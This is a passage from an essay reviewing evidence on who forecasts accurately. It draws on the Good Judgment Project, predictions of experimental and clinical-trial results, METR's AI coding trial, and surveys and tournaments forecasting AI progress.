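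Thinking style matters less than popular accounts suggest. In an earlier study of political experts, Philip Tetlock found that "foxes", who draw on many ideas, were better calibrated than "hedgehogs", who apply one big theory to everything. In the Good Judgment Project, people who called themselves hedgehogs did slightly worse, but the correlation was only 0.09 and not statistically significant. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, added two more years of data and found a similar result. They suspect that questionnaires about thinking style stop working once people learn which answers make them look good.

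### What an hour of training can do

Correlations can't show whether changing a trait would make anyone more accurate, but the project also ran experiments. In the first, reported in Mellers (2014), it randomly assigned volunteers to different kinds of training and to working alone or in teams.

The training in probability took no more than an hour. It taught people to find a comparison class, which means asking how often similar events have happened before. For example, someone forecasting whether a president will lose power within a year should start from how often presidents in a similar position have lost it. The course also covered averaging several estimates, using statistical models where they exist, revising forecasts as news arrives, and common errors such as wishful thinking.

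Among volunteers working alone, those who received training scored between 6% and 12% better than those who didn't in each of the tournament's four years. If the scores followed bell curves, the average trained forecaster did better than about 61% of untrained forecasters in the year with the smallest difference and 73% in the year with the largest. After the first year, people who did well on the reasoning tests didn't benefit noticeably more or less from the training than others did.

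This is a large effect for an hour-long course. About two-thirds of the volunteers had done postgraduate study, yet the course improved their forecasts. Evidently they had not learned everything in it during their studies, or had not learned to apply it to politics. The result also means that a researcher who lacks these habits can pick up some of them quickly.

From the third year, the course included some political science, such as identifying the most important people in a dispute and considering the influence of international institutions. In the fourth year, trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which of the course's principles they had used for each forecast. Those who used comparison classes were more accurate, while the political principles were not linked to any improvement. Forecasters chose which principles to use, so this is weaker evidence than the experiment. Political knowledge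 could still be useful, since an hour-long course can teach a few rules about politics but not the facts covered by the knowledge tests.

Volunteers who returned to the tournament for another year were not significantly more accurate than new ones. Practice seems to have helped only those who kept working on each question, although they may simply have been more motivated.

Each year the project moved the most accurate 2% of its forecasters, whom it called superforecasters, into elite teams. Mellers (2015), in *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions*, concludes that they were "partly discovered and partly created". The project discovered their abilities by scoring their forecasts, but they also worked hard and had good colleagues to argue with. If accuracy depends this much on circumstances, a researcher's quick forecast could be much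 worse than one the same person makes after a month on a good team.

### Doubts about the scores

In 2024 Hauenstein and colleagues reanalysed the project's data and argued that its rules had made some forecasters look better than they were. Forecasters could choose easy questions and wait to answer until the outcome was nearly certain, and both tactics improve a score without any gain in foresight. Mellers summarises their argument in *Adversarial Collaboration on the Forecaster Benefits of Teams and Training* and plans a joint test to settle it.

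Mellers and colleagues had dealt with the first problem by comparing each forecaster only with others who answered the same question, but this doesn't correct for the advantage of answering late. The criticism therefore most weakens the correlations for effort and updating, since the most active forecasters had the most chances to use fresh news. It weakens the correlations for reasoning tests less, unless people who scored well on those tests were also better at exploiting the rules.

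The Hybrid Forecasting Competition, a later tournament run by the same agency, provides a partial check. Its researchers adjusted for the difficulty of each question and for how long before the outcome each forecast was made, and found that tests of reasoning still predicted accuracy. Atanasov and Himmelstein report correlations of 0.15 to 0.20 among 326 volunteers in the first season and about 0.3 among 547 workers recruited and paid online in the second.

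Range restriction may explain the difference, because the volunteers were better educated and probably more alike in ability. But the paid workers also answered about four times as many questions each, which made their accuracy scores less noisy. Either way, 0.3 seems a better estimate of the link in a broad population than the lower figures from volunteers.

### Spotting good forecasters in advance

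Atanasov and Himmelstein collected 89 correlations from 16 papers to find out which signs best identify a good forecaster. The typical correlation for signs other than accuracy itself was 0.20. They then compared many of these signs in one group of 515 Good Judgment Project forecasters, who all worked alone.

The best predictor of forecasters' accuracy was their accuracy on other questions. Atanasov and Himmelstein split each forecaster's questions at random into two halves, and scores on the two halves correlated at 0.74. Accuracy correlated at 0.27 with scores on reasoning tests and at 0.10 with political knowledge. It had almost no correlation with having an advanced degree (0.01) or with forecasters' ratings of their own expertise on the subject (0.00).

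Past accuracy also made most of the other information redundant. When Atanasov and Himmelstein combined past accuracy, forecasting behaviour and test scores in one statistical model, scores for intelligence, political knowledge and open-mindedness no longer improved its predictions enough to be worth including.

The Hybrid Forecasting Competition gave a similar result. Test scores, age, sex and education explained 14% of the differences in accuracy among its volunteers and 11% among its paid workers. Once 20 questions had closed, people's past performance predicted their accuracy better than all of these. With results from 80 questions, a model that included past performance explained 57% of the differences among the volunteers.

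Past accuracy predicts future accuracy less well as time passes. Forecasters' rankings in one season of the Good Judgment Project correlated with their rankings in the next at about 0.4, well below the 0.74 for questions from the same period. People change how hard they work, and last year's record includes some luck. Even so, 0.4 is higher than the correlation between accuracy and any reasoning test in these studies among comparable volunteers.

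The best forecasters stood out more for discrimination, the ability to tell which events would happen, than for calibration. Discrimination on one half of the questions correlated at 0.57 with overall accuracy on the other half, compared with 0.36 for calibration. Most of the forecasters were already fairly well calibrated, so they differed mainly in discrimination. This suggests that a researcher who learns to give sensible, cautious percentages has learned the easier part of the skill.

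Organisers who can't wait for results can measure how close each person's forecasts are to the group's average. This works because the average is usually more accurate than most of the people in the group. In Atanasov and Himmelstein's data, closeness to the average on one half of the questions correlated with accuracy on the other half at 0.60. They recommend such measures for tournaments about distant risks, where nobody will know the answers for decades. However, the method gives lower scores to people who disagree with the group and turn out to be right, while Nanda gives these people extra credit.

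A purpose-built test may identify accurate forecasters better than general tests of reasoning do. A team led by Mark Himmelstein at the Forecasting Research Institute developed *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, which takes an hour, while a large tournament needs months to pick out good forecasters. Some of its tasks are much closer to forecasting than puzzles about shapes are. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* found that sensitivity to base rates and skill at Bayesian reasoning (changing a probability by the right amount when new evidence arrives) both predicted accuracy, even after allowing for general intelligence.

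Both abilities are part of statistics, so researchers have a chance to learn them that most people don't. It is less certain that they apply them to politics, because the statisticians Kahneman and Tversky studied often ignored their own training. Giving the test to a group of researchers would be an easy way to find out.

### Reading other people's intentions

The Good Judgment Project's tests did not measure how well people work out what others know or want. Strategy depends heavily on this skill, but most work on neural networks hardly uses it. Experiments on financial markets provide some evidence on whether this skill differs from mathematical ability.

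Bruguier, Quartz and Bossaerts (2010), in *Exploring the Nature of "Trader Intuition"*, scanned people's brains while they watched replays of trading in small experimental markets. In some of these markets, a few insiders had private information about what an asset was worth. People without that information can still learn something from price movements, because the insiders' trades partly reveal it. The scans suggested that viewers used brain regions associated with thinking about other minds when insiders were present.

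Bruguier, Quartz and Bossaerts then asked a few dozen students to predict price changes and gave them two tests of mind-reading and one of mathematics. Students who were good at predicting prices in markets with insiders tended to do well on both mind-reading tests, but mathematics scores were not significantly linked to how well students predicted.

This looks like the separation between technical and strategic ability that Nanda's argument predicts, but the sample was far too small to establish it. With 40 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.31 to be statistically significant. If the true correlation with mathematics were 0.2, which is typical of correlations between reasoning tests and forecasting, it would go undetected about three times out of four.

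Later work supports the finding about mind-reading but suggests that analytical skill matters too. Corgnet, DeSantis and Porter (2018), in *What Makes a Good Trader?*, found that successful traders in experimental markets needed both mind-reading and the ability to resist tempting wrong answers, because knowing that a price contained good information helped only those who could reason correctly from it. A minister's plans are also much harder to read than a market price, and nobody seems to have tested whether mind-reading scores predict how accurately people forecast politics.

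### How many of these traits researchers are likely to have

Research selects strongly for abstract reasoning and skill with numbers, because universities and employers test both repeatedly. Many researchers also learn the statistics behind good forecasting. But nothing about training neural networks selects for knowledge of current affairs, skill at judging what politicians will do, or the patience to follow a political question for months. Researchers may be more open-minded than other people, because experiments regularly force them to give up ideas they like, but a researcher who accepts this in the laboratory may not do so in politics.

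The measured correlation between reasoning and forecasting, 0.3, can be used to re-estimate how strongly general ability could link research skill to forecasting. If reasoning is all that the two skills share, the correlation between them is the product of their correlations with reasoning. Nobody knows how strongly research skill correlates with reasoning, but 0.6 is a generous guess. Multiplying that by 0.3 gives 0.18, well below the low guess of 0.3 from the theory of general ability. To reach 0.3, the correlation between reasoning and forecasting would have to be 0.5. Better measurement and a broader sample might raise it that far. Otherwise, research skill and forecasting would correlate at 0.3 only if researchers and good forecasters shared something besides reasoning, such as a habit of checking base rates.

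Two studies of life scientists measured the link more directly, using the h-index, which reflects how often other researchers cite someone's work (a scientist with an h-index of 20 has 20 papers with at least 20 citations each). Atanasov and Himmelstein report that the h-index correlated with the accuracy of the scientists' predictions at 0.00 in one study and 0.15 in the other. These figures may understate the link, because citations are a crude measure of research skill and everyone in such samples has already passed through years of selection. But the scientists were predicting the results of research in their own field, where a good research record should help most, so it would be surprising if the same record were a much better guide to the accuracy of their forecasts about governments.

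## How well researchers predict the results of experiments

Choosing an experiment involves guessing how it will turn out, so predicting results should be part of research taste. Several groups of scientists have tested whether eminent or specialised researchers predict results in their own field better than others.

### A typing task and 208 academics

*Predicting Experimental Results* (DellaVigna and Pope, 2017) describes an experiment in which nearly 10,000 online workers alternately pressed the "a" and "b" keys for ten minutes, scoring a point for each pair. Everyone earned a dollar for taking part. DellaVigna and Pope randomly assigned the workers to 18 groups, whose instructions differed in one paragraph. Some workers earned a bonus for every 100 points. Others earned money for the Red Cross, waited four weeks for their bonus, or got no bonus but read that many people had scored over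 2,000.

Before looking at the full results, DellaVigna and Pope asked academics to predict the average score in 15 of the groups. To show how workers responded to money, they revealed the scores of the other three: 1,521 points with no bonus, 2,029 with one cent per 100 points, and 2,175 with ten cents. Of the 314 economists and psychologists they approached, 208 gave a full set of forecasts. Five forecasters, drawn at random, could each win up to $1,000, depending on their accuracy.

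The academics predicted well as a group. Their average forecasts correlated with the results at 0.77 and missed by 93 points on average, about 5% of a typical score. Individual academics missed by 169 points on average, and 96% of them were less accurate than the group's average forecast. Averaging the forecasts of five randomly chosen academics cut the typical miss to 114 points, which supports Larrick and Feiler's advice to consult about five judges.

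Averaging forecasts can't remove an error that all the forecasters share. The academics' largest miss was on a bonus of one cent per 1,000 points, where they expected a score of 1,657 and the workers reached 1,883. Some economists think that paying people very little can motivate them less than paying nothing, and many of the academics may have relied on that idea.

### Rank, fame and specialism

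Senior academics predicted no better than junior ones. Full professors missed by 16 points more than assistant professors, and associate professors by 24 points more. The margin of error is wide, but at its most favourable end full professors are better by only about one point. The least-cited academics were the most accurate. Behavioural economists, who study this kind of question, did about as well as psychologists and economic theorists. Academics who had published on a topic, such as charitable giving, did slightly worse on the groups that tested it. That difference may be chance, but the data rule out an advantage of more than nine points.

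DellaVigna and Pope gave the same survey to students and to other online workers. The table shows how far off each group's forecasts were, and how well they ranked the 15 sets of instructions from least to most effective (1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance).

| Forecasters | Number | Average miss, in points | Ranking by a typical individual | Ranking by the group's average forecast |
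|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | 208 | 169 | 0.41 | 0.83 |
| PhD students in economics | 147 | 168 | 0.48 | 0.86 |
| Undergraduates | 158 | 188 | 0.45 | 0.87 |
| Business (MBA) students | 160 | 198 | 0.37 | 0.71 |
| Online workers | 762 | 272 | 0.42 | 0.95 |

The PhD students did at least as well as the academics on every measure in the table. The online workers' forecasts were further off than random numbers between 1,500 and 2,200 would have been. They mostly guessed too low across the board, perhaps because the survey's sliders started at the low end. But they ranked the instructions as well as the academics did, so the academics were better only at judging how hard people would work in general. Expertise made no difference in predicting which incentive works best, which is probably what a manager would ask.

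Forecasters' accuracy on an earlier question was a better guide to their accuracy on others than their academic title. One of the 15 questions needed only simple arithmetic, because its bonus of four cents lay between two bonuses whose results the forecasters had already seen. Online workers who came 100 points closer on that question came about 31 points closer on the others, and students came about 24 points closer. DellaVigna and Pope used this question, together with effort and confidence, to select the most promising fifth of the students, who predicted the results more accurately than the academics did.

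The same method barely worked among the academics. Those who did 100 points better on the four-cent question did only about 10 points better on the others, and the fifth of academics the method selected did no better than the rest. Either the academics hardly differed in lasting skill at this task, or 15 forecasts each were too few to reveal the differences. Citations can't predict differences that are tiny or hidden by noise, so the lack of a link between citations and accuracy is weaker evidence than it seems. The comparison with PhD students is stronger evidence because it averages over many people and covers a much wider range of experience.

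The academics also misjudged who would be accurate. They wrongly expected the 15 most-cited among them to do better than the others and PhD students to do worse. If economists can't tell which of their colleagues predict well, conference audiences probably can't either.

The forecasters spent about 20 minutes on an artificial task, and DellaVigna and Pope think experts might do better where knowledge of institutions matters, as in health insurance. The results seem solid, since the pair later got similar ones with different volunteers and a different task, according to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school.

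### Replications and clinical trials

Scientists have also predicted whether published findings would replicate when another team repeated the experiment. Anna Dreber, Colin Camerer and their colleagues collected these predictions in surveys and in prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if a finding replicates. The price of a contract serves as a probability. *Probabilistic forecasting of replication studies* describes two of these projects, which covered 18 economics experiments and 21 social science studies from *Nature* and *Science*.

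Gordon, Viganola and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting replicability*, pooled four projects and concluded that scientists know something about which findings will replicate. *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes* reports that market prices correctly predicted whether a finding would replicate in 76 of 104 cases (73%), and survey answers did so in 68 of 103 (66%). Random guessing would do at least as well as the survey about once in a thousand attempts.

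These predictions come from whole groups, and DellaVigna and Pope point out that the early projects did not look closely at which individuals were accurate. Some of the knowledge may also be common sense. *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes* notes that even lay people seem to predict better than chance.

Cancer researchers did much worse. Benjamin, Mandel and Kimmelman (2017), in *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, asked 138 of them about repeats of six mouse experiments. On average, they gave a 75% chance that a repeat would find a statistically significant effect. None of the five repeats with results by then had found one. Including questions about the size of the effects, the researchers' average Brier score was 0.40, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every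 time. More confident researchers did worse.

This study offers some evidence that more eminent researchers predict results better. Researchers with a higher h-index were slightly more accurate, with a correlation of 0.15, apparently the figure that Atanasov and Himmelstein cite. However, specialists tended to do worse on the studies closest to their own work. Because all five studies failed, a forecaster could score well by being pessimistic about everything. The eminent researchers were more pessimistic, but these data don't show whether they could pick out weak studies or simply trusted their field less.

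A later study, *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* (Benjamin, Hey and colleagues, 2022), surveyed 740 scientists who were about to run a medical trial. Each gave the probability that the treatment in their own trial would succeed on its main measure, that the trial would recruit enough patients, and that it would finish on time. The table gives the results for the trials whose outcomes were known by 2019. Its last column shows how often an investigator who succeeded had given a higher probability than one who failed, where 50% is chance.

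| Question | Average forecast | How often it happened | Brier score | Success given the higher probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment succeeds | 60% | 43% | 0.25 | 76% |
| Enough patients join | 79% | 43% | 0.38 | 64% |
| Trial finishes on time | 72% | 13% | 0.52 | 55% |

People in the same profession answered both scientific and organisational questions. Whether a treatment works depends mainly on biology, while finishing on time depends on hospitals, regulators and patients. The investigators had some ability to tell successful treatments from unsuccessful ones, but almost none to tell trials that would finish on time from those that would be late, even though they were running the trials themselves. They would have scored 0.14 instead of 0.52 if they had given every trial a 27% chance of finishing on time, the rate for similar trials.

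This fits the idea that scientific judgement doesn't extend to institutions, but delays may simply be harder for anyone to foresee, and people tend to be too optimistic about their own schedules. Benjamin and colleagues got replies from only one in six of the scientists they invited. Each investigator answered each question only once, so the study can't show whether those with the best scientific judgement were better or worse than others at predicting delays.

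### AI researchers choosing between ideas

The closest test of AI researchers themselves is *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025), which used ideas from conference papers. Participants read descriptions of two methods for the same purpose, such as two ways of tricking a chatbot into breaking its rules, and predicted which had done better on a set of standard tests. The participants were 25 researchers who work on language models, five for each of five topics. About two-thirds had published on the topic they were judging, and on average they had written nearly 19 papers.

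The researchers spent about nine minutes on each pair of ideas. The majority vote of the five on each pair was right for 22 of the 45 pairs, or 48.9%. Wen and colleagues also trained a language model, GPT-4.1, on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier comparisons and gave it access to summaries of older papers. This system was right for 29 of the same pairs, or 64.4%.

Wen and colleagues also calculated a "ceiling" for human performance of 60% by keeping only the best researcher on each topic. But they chose the best after seeing the answers. Each researcher judged about nine pairs, and if five people judged nine pairs by tossing coins, the luckiest would on average get 69% right. The 60% is therefore no evidence that any of the researchers had skill.

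One objection is that the ideas were too similar to tell apart. Authors and reviewers have already discarded most ideas that obviously fail, so published pairs are harder to judge than the choices a researcher faces at the start of a project. This resembles range restriction, except that the ideas have been selected rather than the people. The 45 pairs also seem to have been unusually hard, since the trained system got 77% right on the full set of 1,585 pairs.

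That same 77% score shows that descriptions of published ideas usually contain useful clues. GPT-4.1 couldn't find them, and scored close to 50%, until it was trained on the outcomes of thousands of past comparisons, as Kahneman and Klein's account of expertise would predict. Few researchers ever see the results of that many experiments, and those they do see are mostly successes, because failed ideas are seldom published.

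The small sample is a more serious objection. A score of 22 out of 45 is compatible with a true accuracy from about 35% to 63%, and the system's lead of seven pairs could be luck. If the experts' true accuracy were 60%, Wen and colleagues would have needed about 200 pairs to have a good chance of distinguishing it from guessing. They also tested the system on 33 pairs involving unpublished ideas, and it got 21 right. Guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve. The experts may have been moderately good at the task, though the study shows they were not excellent. Wen and colleagues did not report whether the more cited experts did better, and nine judgements each would have been too few to tell.

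### Agreement between safety researchers

Scoring a choice between research proposals by its results means waiting until someone has carried them out. The TASTE benchmark avoids this delay by using researchers' preferences instead of results. Its ten safety researchers had six months to four years of experience. They agreed so little at first that the final benchmark contains only 92 pairs of proposals, chosen for clear and confident preferences.

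After discussion alone, the researchers' agreement across all judgements fell slightly, from 53% to 49%. It rose only among judgements in which they reported strong confidence, from 59% to 68%, and the 68% is based on just 65 comparisons. Baig and colleagues attribute 23% of the disagreements to different expectations about matters such as whether a technique would work. They attribute another 21% to differences in how the researchers weighed importance, novelty and practicality, which no experiment could settle.

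Researchers can agree with each other and still be wrong, for example if they all favour the same fashionable method. In Wen and colleagues' study, researchers sided with their group's majority 75% of the time, but the majority was right only 49% of the time. Much of that agreement was automatic, because each person's own vote counted towards the majority. Five people voting by coin toss would side with their majority 69% of the time.

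Disagreement, however, does limit accuracy. If one proposal in each pair is better, then when two people choose differently, one of them is wrong. Safety researchers who disagree on 47% of pairs must therefore be wrong at least 23.5% of the time on average. If they are equally skilled and make independent mistakes, each is right about 62% of the time. A young researcher who asks one experienced colleague which of two projects to pursue may get advice that is only slightly better than a coin toss, at least when the choice isn't obvious.

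AI models agreed with the researchers less than the researchers agreed with each other. In August 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 had the highest score of the models at 60%, compared with an estimated 77% for the researchers. The other models scored no better than chance. Each score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Baig and colleagues found that Fable 5 reached 69% on pairs of proposals that answered different questions. When both proposals answered the same question, models gave too much weight to how well each proposal answered it. These scores measure how well a model predicts researchers' preferences, so a model with better judgement than the researchers would lose marks wherever it disagreed with them.

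### Forecasts of a trial of AI coding tools

METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, collected forecasts of how much AI helps people with their work, a question much closer to those that AI researchers face in public. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly chose which ones allowed AI.

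Before the results came out, 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts from leading AI companies and universities read a detailed description of the trial and predicted its outcome. Most could earn up to $50 for accuracy, and the rest up to $100. On average, the economists predicted that AI would shorten the tasks by 39%, and the machine-learning experts predicted 38%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI, with a margin of error from 2% to 39% longer.

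Knowing how AI systems work gave the machine-learning experts no visible advantage over economists. Both groups may have reasoned from the same evidence, since earlier experiments had found that AI shortened simpler programming tasks by 21% and 56%. Starting from past cases is usually good practice, but these cases were misleading because the programmers in the trial knew their own large projects so well that AI had less to offer them. Everyone was also forecasting the same number, so one surprising result made them all look like poor forecasters, and a single trial can't show how well machine-learning experts predict in general.

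The programmers made the same mistake about themselves. They expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%. But they were good at comparing tasks. Their forecasts of how long each task would take correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, and AI did not slow them down on the tasks where they had expected it to help most. DellaVigna and Pope's online workers and the investigators running clinical trials also judged which of several things would do better more accurately than they judged the overall level. An AI researcher may likewise be right about which jobs AI will change first but wrong about how much it will change them.

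The experts were wrong about METR's original trial, but they may have been roughly right about programmers using newer tools a year later. In an experiment that METR began in August 2025, ten of the original programmers finished tasks 18% faster with AI and 47 new ones finished 4% faster, though both margins of error included no effect. METR (2026) thinks the true gain was probably larger, because many programmers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without it.

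METR (2025) suspected that the slowdown would not last, and thought the conclusion that "people are bad at estimating speedup" was more likely to hold. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Of all the groups surveyed, METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in the value of their work. METR suspects they were more cautious because they remembered how badly people had estimated speedup in the earlier trial.

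### Whether prediction is a separate skill

Good researchers may not need to predict well. When an experiment takes an afternoon, someone who runs ten a week and reads the results correctly will soon overtake someone who predicts better but runs only one. If researchers advance by correcting their guesses quickly, excellent researchers can rise in a field without being selected for foresight. They would then be at a disadvantage on questions they can't test, as Nanda argues. Foresight should matter more where each attempt is expensive, as in training the largest AI models, but these studies did not test the people who make such decisions.

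The studies also measured researchers' standing more often than their skill, and a few forecasts are a noisy measure of foresight. For example, if citations correlate with research skill at 0.5, short-survey scores correlate with foresight at 0.5, and research skill correlates with foresight at 0.6, then citations and survey scores will correlate at only 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15, provided nothing else connects them. Benjamin and colleagues found that same correlation among cancer researchers. The evidence is therefore consistent with a fairly strong link between doing research well and predicting its results.

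This evidence is much harder to reconcile with the common practice of trusting the most eminent person. Journalists and conference organisers can see people's titles and reputations but not their skill, and in these studies titles and reputations were of little use in identifying who would predict accurately, even within their own field.

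## How well AI researchers have forecast AI

Researchers who struggle to predict which of two methods will work better may still foresee where their field is heading, because progress in a field averages over thousands of experiments. AI researchers should also forecast AI better than they forecast other subjects. Several surveys and tournaments have collected forecasts of AI that can now be compared with what happened. None sorted participants by research skill, so they can show whether working on AI helps people forecast it, but not whether better researchers forecast it better.

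### Surveys and their wording

In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), one of the earliest comparisons of expert and non-expert forecasts, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala gathered 95 predictions, published since the 1950s, of when human-level AI would arrive. Experts' dates had much the same spread as other people's, and over a third of all the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away. Most of the predicted dates were still in the future, so Armstrong and Sotala could not score them. But if experts had known something useful about the timing, their dates would probably have differed from everyone else's.

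In 2016 the research project AI Impacts asked 352 machine-learning researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. According to Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, the group as a whole gave this an even chance of happening by 2058. Zhang and colleagues put a similar question to 296 researchers in 2019 and got 2060. AI Impacts also got 2060 in 2022, but got 2047 in 2023, after ChatGPT's release.

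The wording of a question can change the answers by much more than that. The 2023 survey also asked when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The answer was 2116, 69 years later than the answer for every task, although machines that can do every task can presumably do every job. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) explains the gap partly by the time businesses would need to adopt the machines, but respondents were told to consider only what was feasible.

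Researchers' forecasts even depend on the form of the question. Zhang and colleagues asked some researchers for the year by which the chance would reach 50%, and others for the chance within a given number of years. Those asked for a year gave timelines 57% shorter, equivalent to 17 years instead of 40. AI Impacts found the same effect among online workers, so it isn't limited to researchers. But it suggests that many researchers had no settled forecast and made one up for the survey, as they might when asked after a talk.

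Researchers' short-range and long-range forecasts also did not move together. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues resurveyed 49 people from the 2016 survey. This group had put the even chance 46 years away in 2016 and put it 57 years away in 2019, though with so few people the difference could be random. The researchers newly surveyed in 2019 expected several milestones much sooner than the 2016 group had. For example, they expected AI to write a bestselling novel 25 years sooner.

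These surveys may under-represent the most eminent people. Researchers who answered the 2019 survey had a lower average h-index than those who ignored it.

### Scoring the 2016 survey

The 2016 survey also asked about 32 narrower tasks, such as transcribing speech or folding laundry as well as a person can. For each task, researchers estimated how many years it would take to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. Levermore (2023) scored the median answers in February 2023, judging which tasks an AI system had publicly achieved. The table groups the tasks by the probability the researchers had given for that date.

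| Probability researchers gave | Number of tasks | Tasks achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 4 | 0 |
| 10–49% | 20 | 6 |
| 50–89% | 7 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 1 |

The researchers had expected about nine of these achievements and Levermore counted ten, so they were almost exactly right about the overall pace. Their Brier score was 0.21. It would have been worse if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long (about 0.27) or to come 1.5 times sooner (0.29).

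The score is weaker evidence that the researchers knew which tasks would come first. Someone who gave all 32 tasks the same 31% chance would also have scored 0.21, though they could only have known to choose 31% in hindsight. Levermore's method rounds most forecasts down, which penalises the researchers, but estimating the probabilities between the three dates gives a similar score of 0.22. Levermore also randomly reassigned the forecasts among the tasks, got 0.31, and took this as slight evidence that the researchers knew which areas would progress fastest. But that was a single shuffle. The average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27, and about one in nine would score at least as well as the researchers.

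METR's programmers, like DellaVigna and Pope's online workers, were good at ranking but misjudged the overall level. The AI researchers judged the overall level well but were poor at ranking, although 32 tasks are too few to be sure.

The count of ten is uncertain. Levermore was 90% confident that the true number lay between 7 and 15. The survey questions were about what a well-funded laboratory could do if it tried, but Levermore could check only what laboratories had done and announced. Some of Levermore's judgements are also easy to dispute. For example, Levermore counted writing a high-school essay that would get high marks as not yet achieved, three months after ChatGPT's release. If the true number was 15, the researchers had expected progress to be considerably slower than it was.

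By the middle of 2026, ten years after the survey, 28 of the 32 tasks had passed the date by which researchers gave AI an even chance of doing them. The dates for the other four were much further off. The longest forecast, 50 years, was for finding and proving theorems good enough for the top mathematics journals. AI can already do this. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) noted in August that language models could solve important open problems in mathematics. Systems this capable should also be able to win the Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics competition, which researchers had expected to take AI 35 years. Researchers had given AI a 10% chance of proving such theorems within ten years, so they hadn't ruled this out, but AI has clearly advanced in mathematics far faster than they expected.

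In 2023 Levermore thought AI had fallen behind the forecasts in robotics and games, but it has since made progress in games. According to *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 finished the video game *Pokémon Red* in May after months of play, and Anthropic's Fable finished *Pokémon FireRed* in June in about 50 hours. The survey's milestone was to play any randomly chosen computer game, so finishing two games from one series doesn't show that AI has reached it. A full update would require rejudging all 22 tasks that Levermore counted as unachieved.

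### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Surveys of researchers alone can't show whether anyone else would have forecast better, but a 2022 tournament allows a comparison. The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, on subjects including AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. From June to October they made forecasts, argued with one another and revised their answers. The organisers rewarded persuasive explanations as well as accuracy.

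By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The institute reports the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. With a difference of that size, an average member of the most accurate group did better than about 57% of the least accurate group.

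Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the typical participant. That would put an average member of the public at about the 3rd percentile among participants. Some of this gap may reflect effort, because participants had months to work on their answers.

Individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, much more than choosing the better group would have done, but the median still didn't beat the trend rule.

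Trends and forecasts failed most visibly on AI. The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual outcome on four measures of AI progress. MATH consists of competition problems, MMLU of exam questions in dozens of subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long passages. The fourth measure is the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems achieved gold-medal performance in July 2025.

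| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

### Whether the experts knew better

People who work on AI didn't expect this progress either. They gave each of the four results less than an even chance, though their forecasts were less wrong than those of the other forecasters.

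How much this favours the experts depends on how closely the four results are connected. The experts gave each one between two and four times the superforecasters' probability. If the results were independent, these ratios could be multiplied, and someone who had trusted the two groups equally should now favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four results followed from the rapid improvement of large language models, and three are about mathematics or exams. If they count as a single result, the odds are only about 3 to 1. The right odds are somewhere between these, probably closer to 3 to 1.

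The results on green technology suggest another explanation. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts again expected faster progress than the superforecasters, but this time it made them less accurate.

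Perhaps experts simply tend to expect fast technical progress, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. The experts who were wrong about hydrogen may not have been the AI specialists. People may choose a field because they expect it to advance quickly, in which case specialists in any technology would tend to overestimate how fast it will progress.

Knowledge should help people tell which technologies will advance quickly, not just lead them to expect fast progress everywhere. The tournament gave no sign that the experts were better at this than the superforecasters, but two climate questions and one burst of AI progress were unlikely to reveal such an ability. The groups' equal overall scores are more consistent with a difference in optimism than with a large difference in knowledge.

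The timing of the results may also have made the experts look better. A forecast that AI will win an Olympiad gold in 2035 is proved wrong as soon as AI wins one in 2025, but a forecast of 2030 can't be proved too optimistic until 2030. Early results on questions that ask for a date therefore tend to expose the forecasts that were too cautious. More questions will be settled in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people in all areas, exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

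The institute had hoped to use the accuracy of people's short-range forecasts to judge whose views about the distant future deserve more trust. But it found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of various risks to humanity by 2100.

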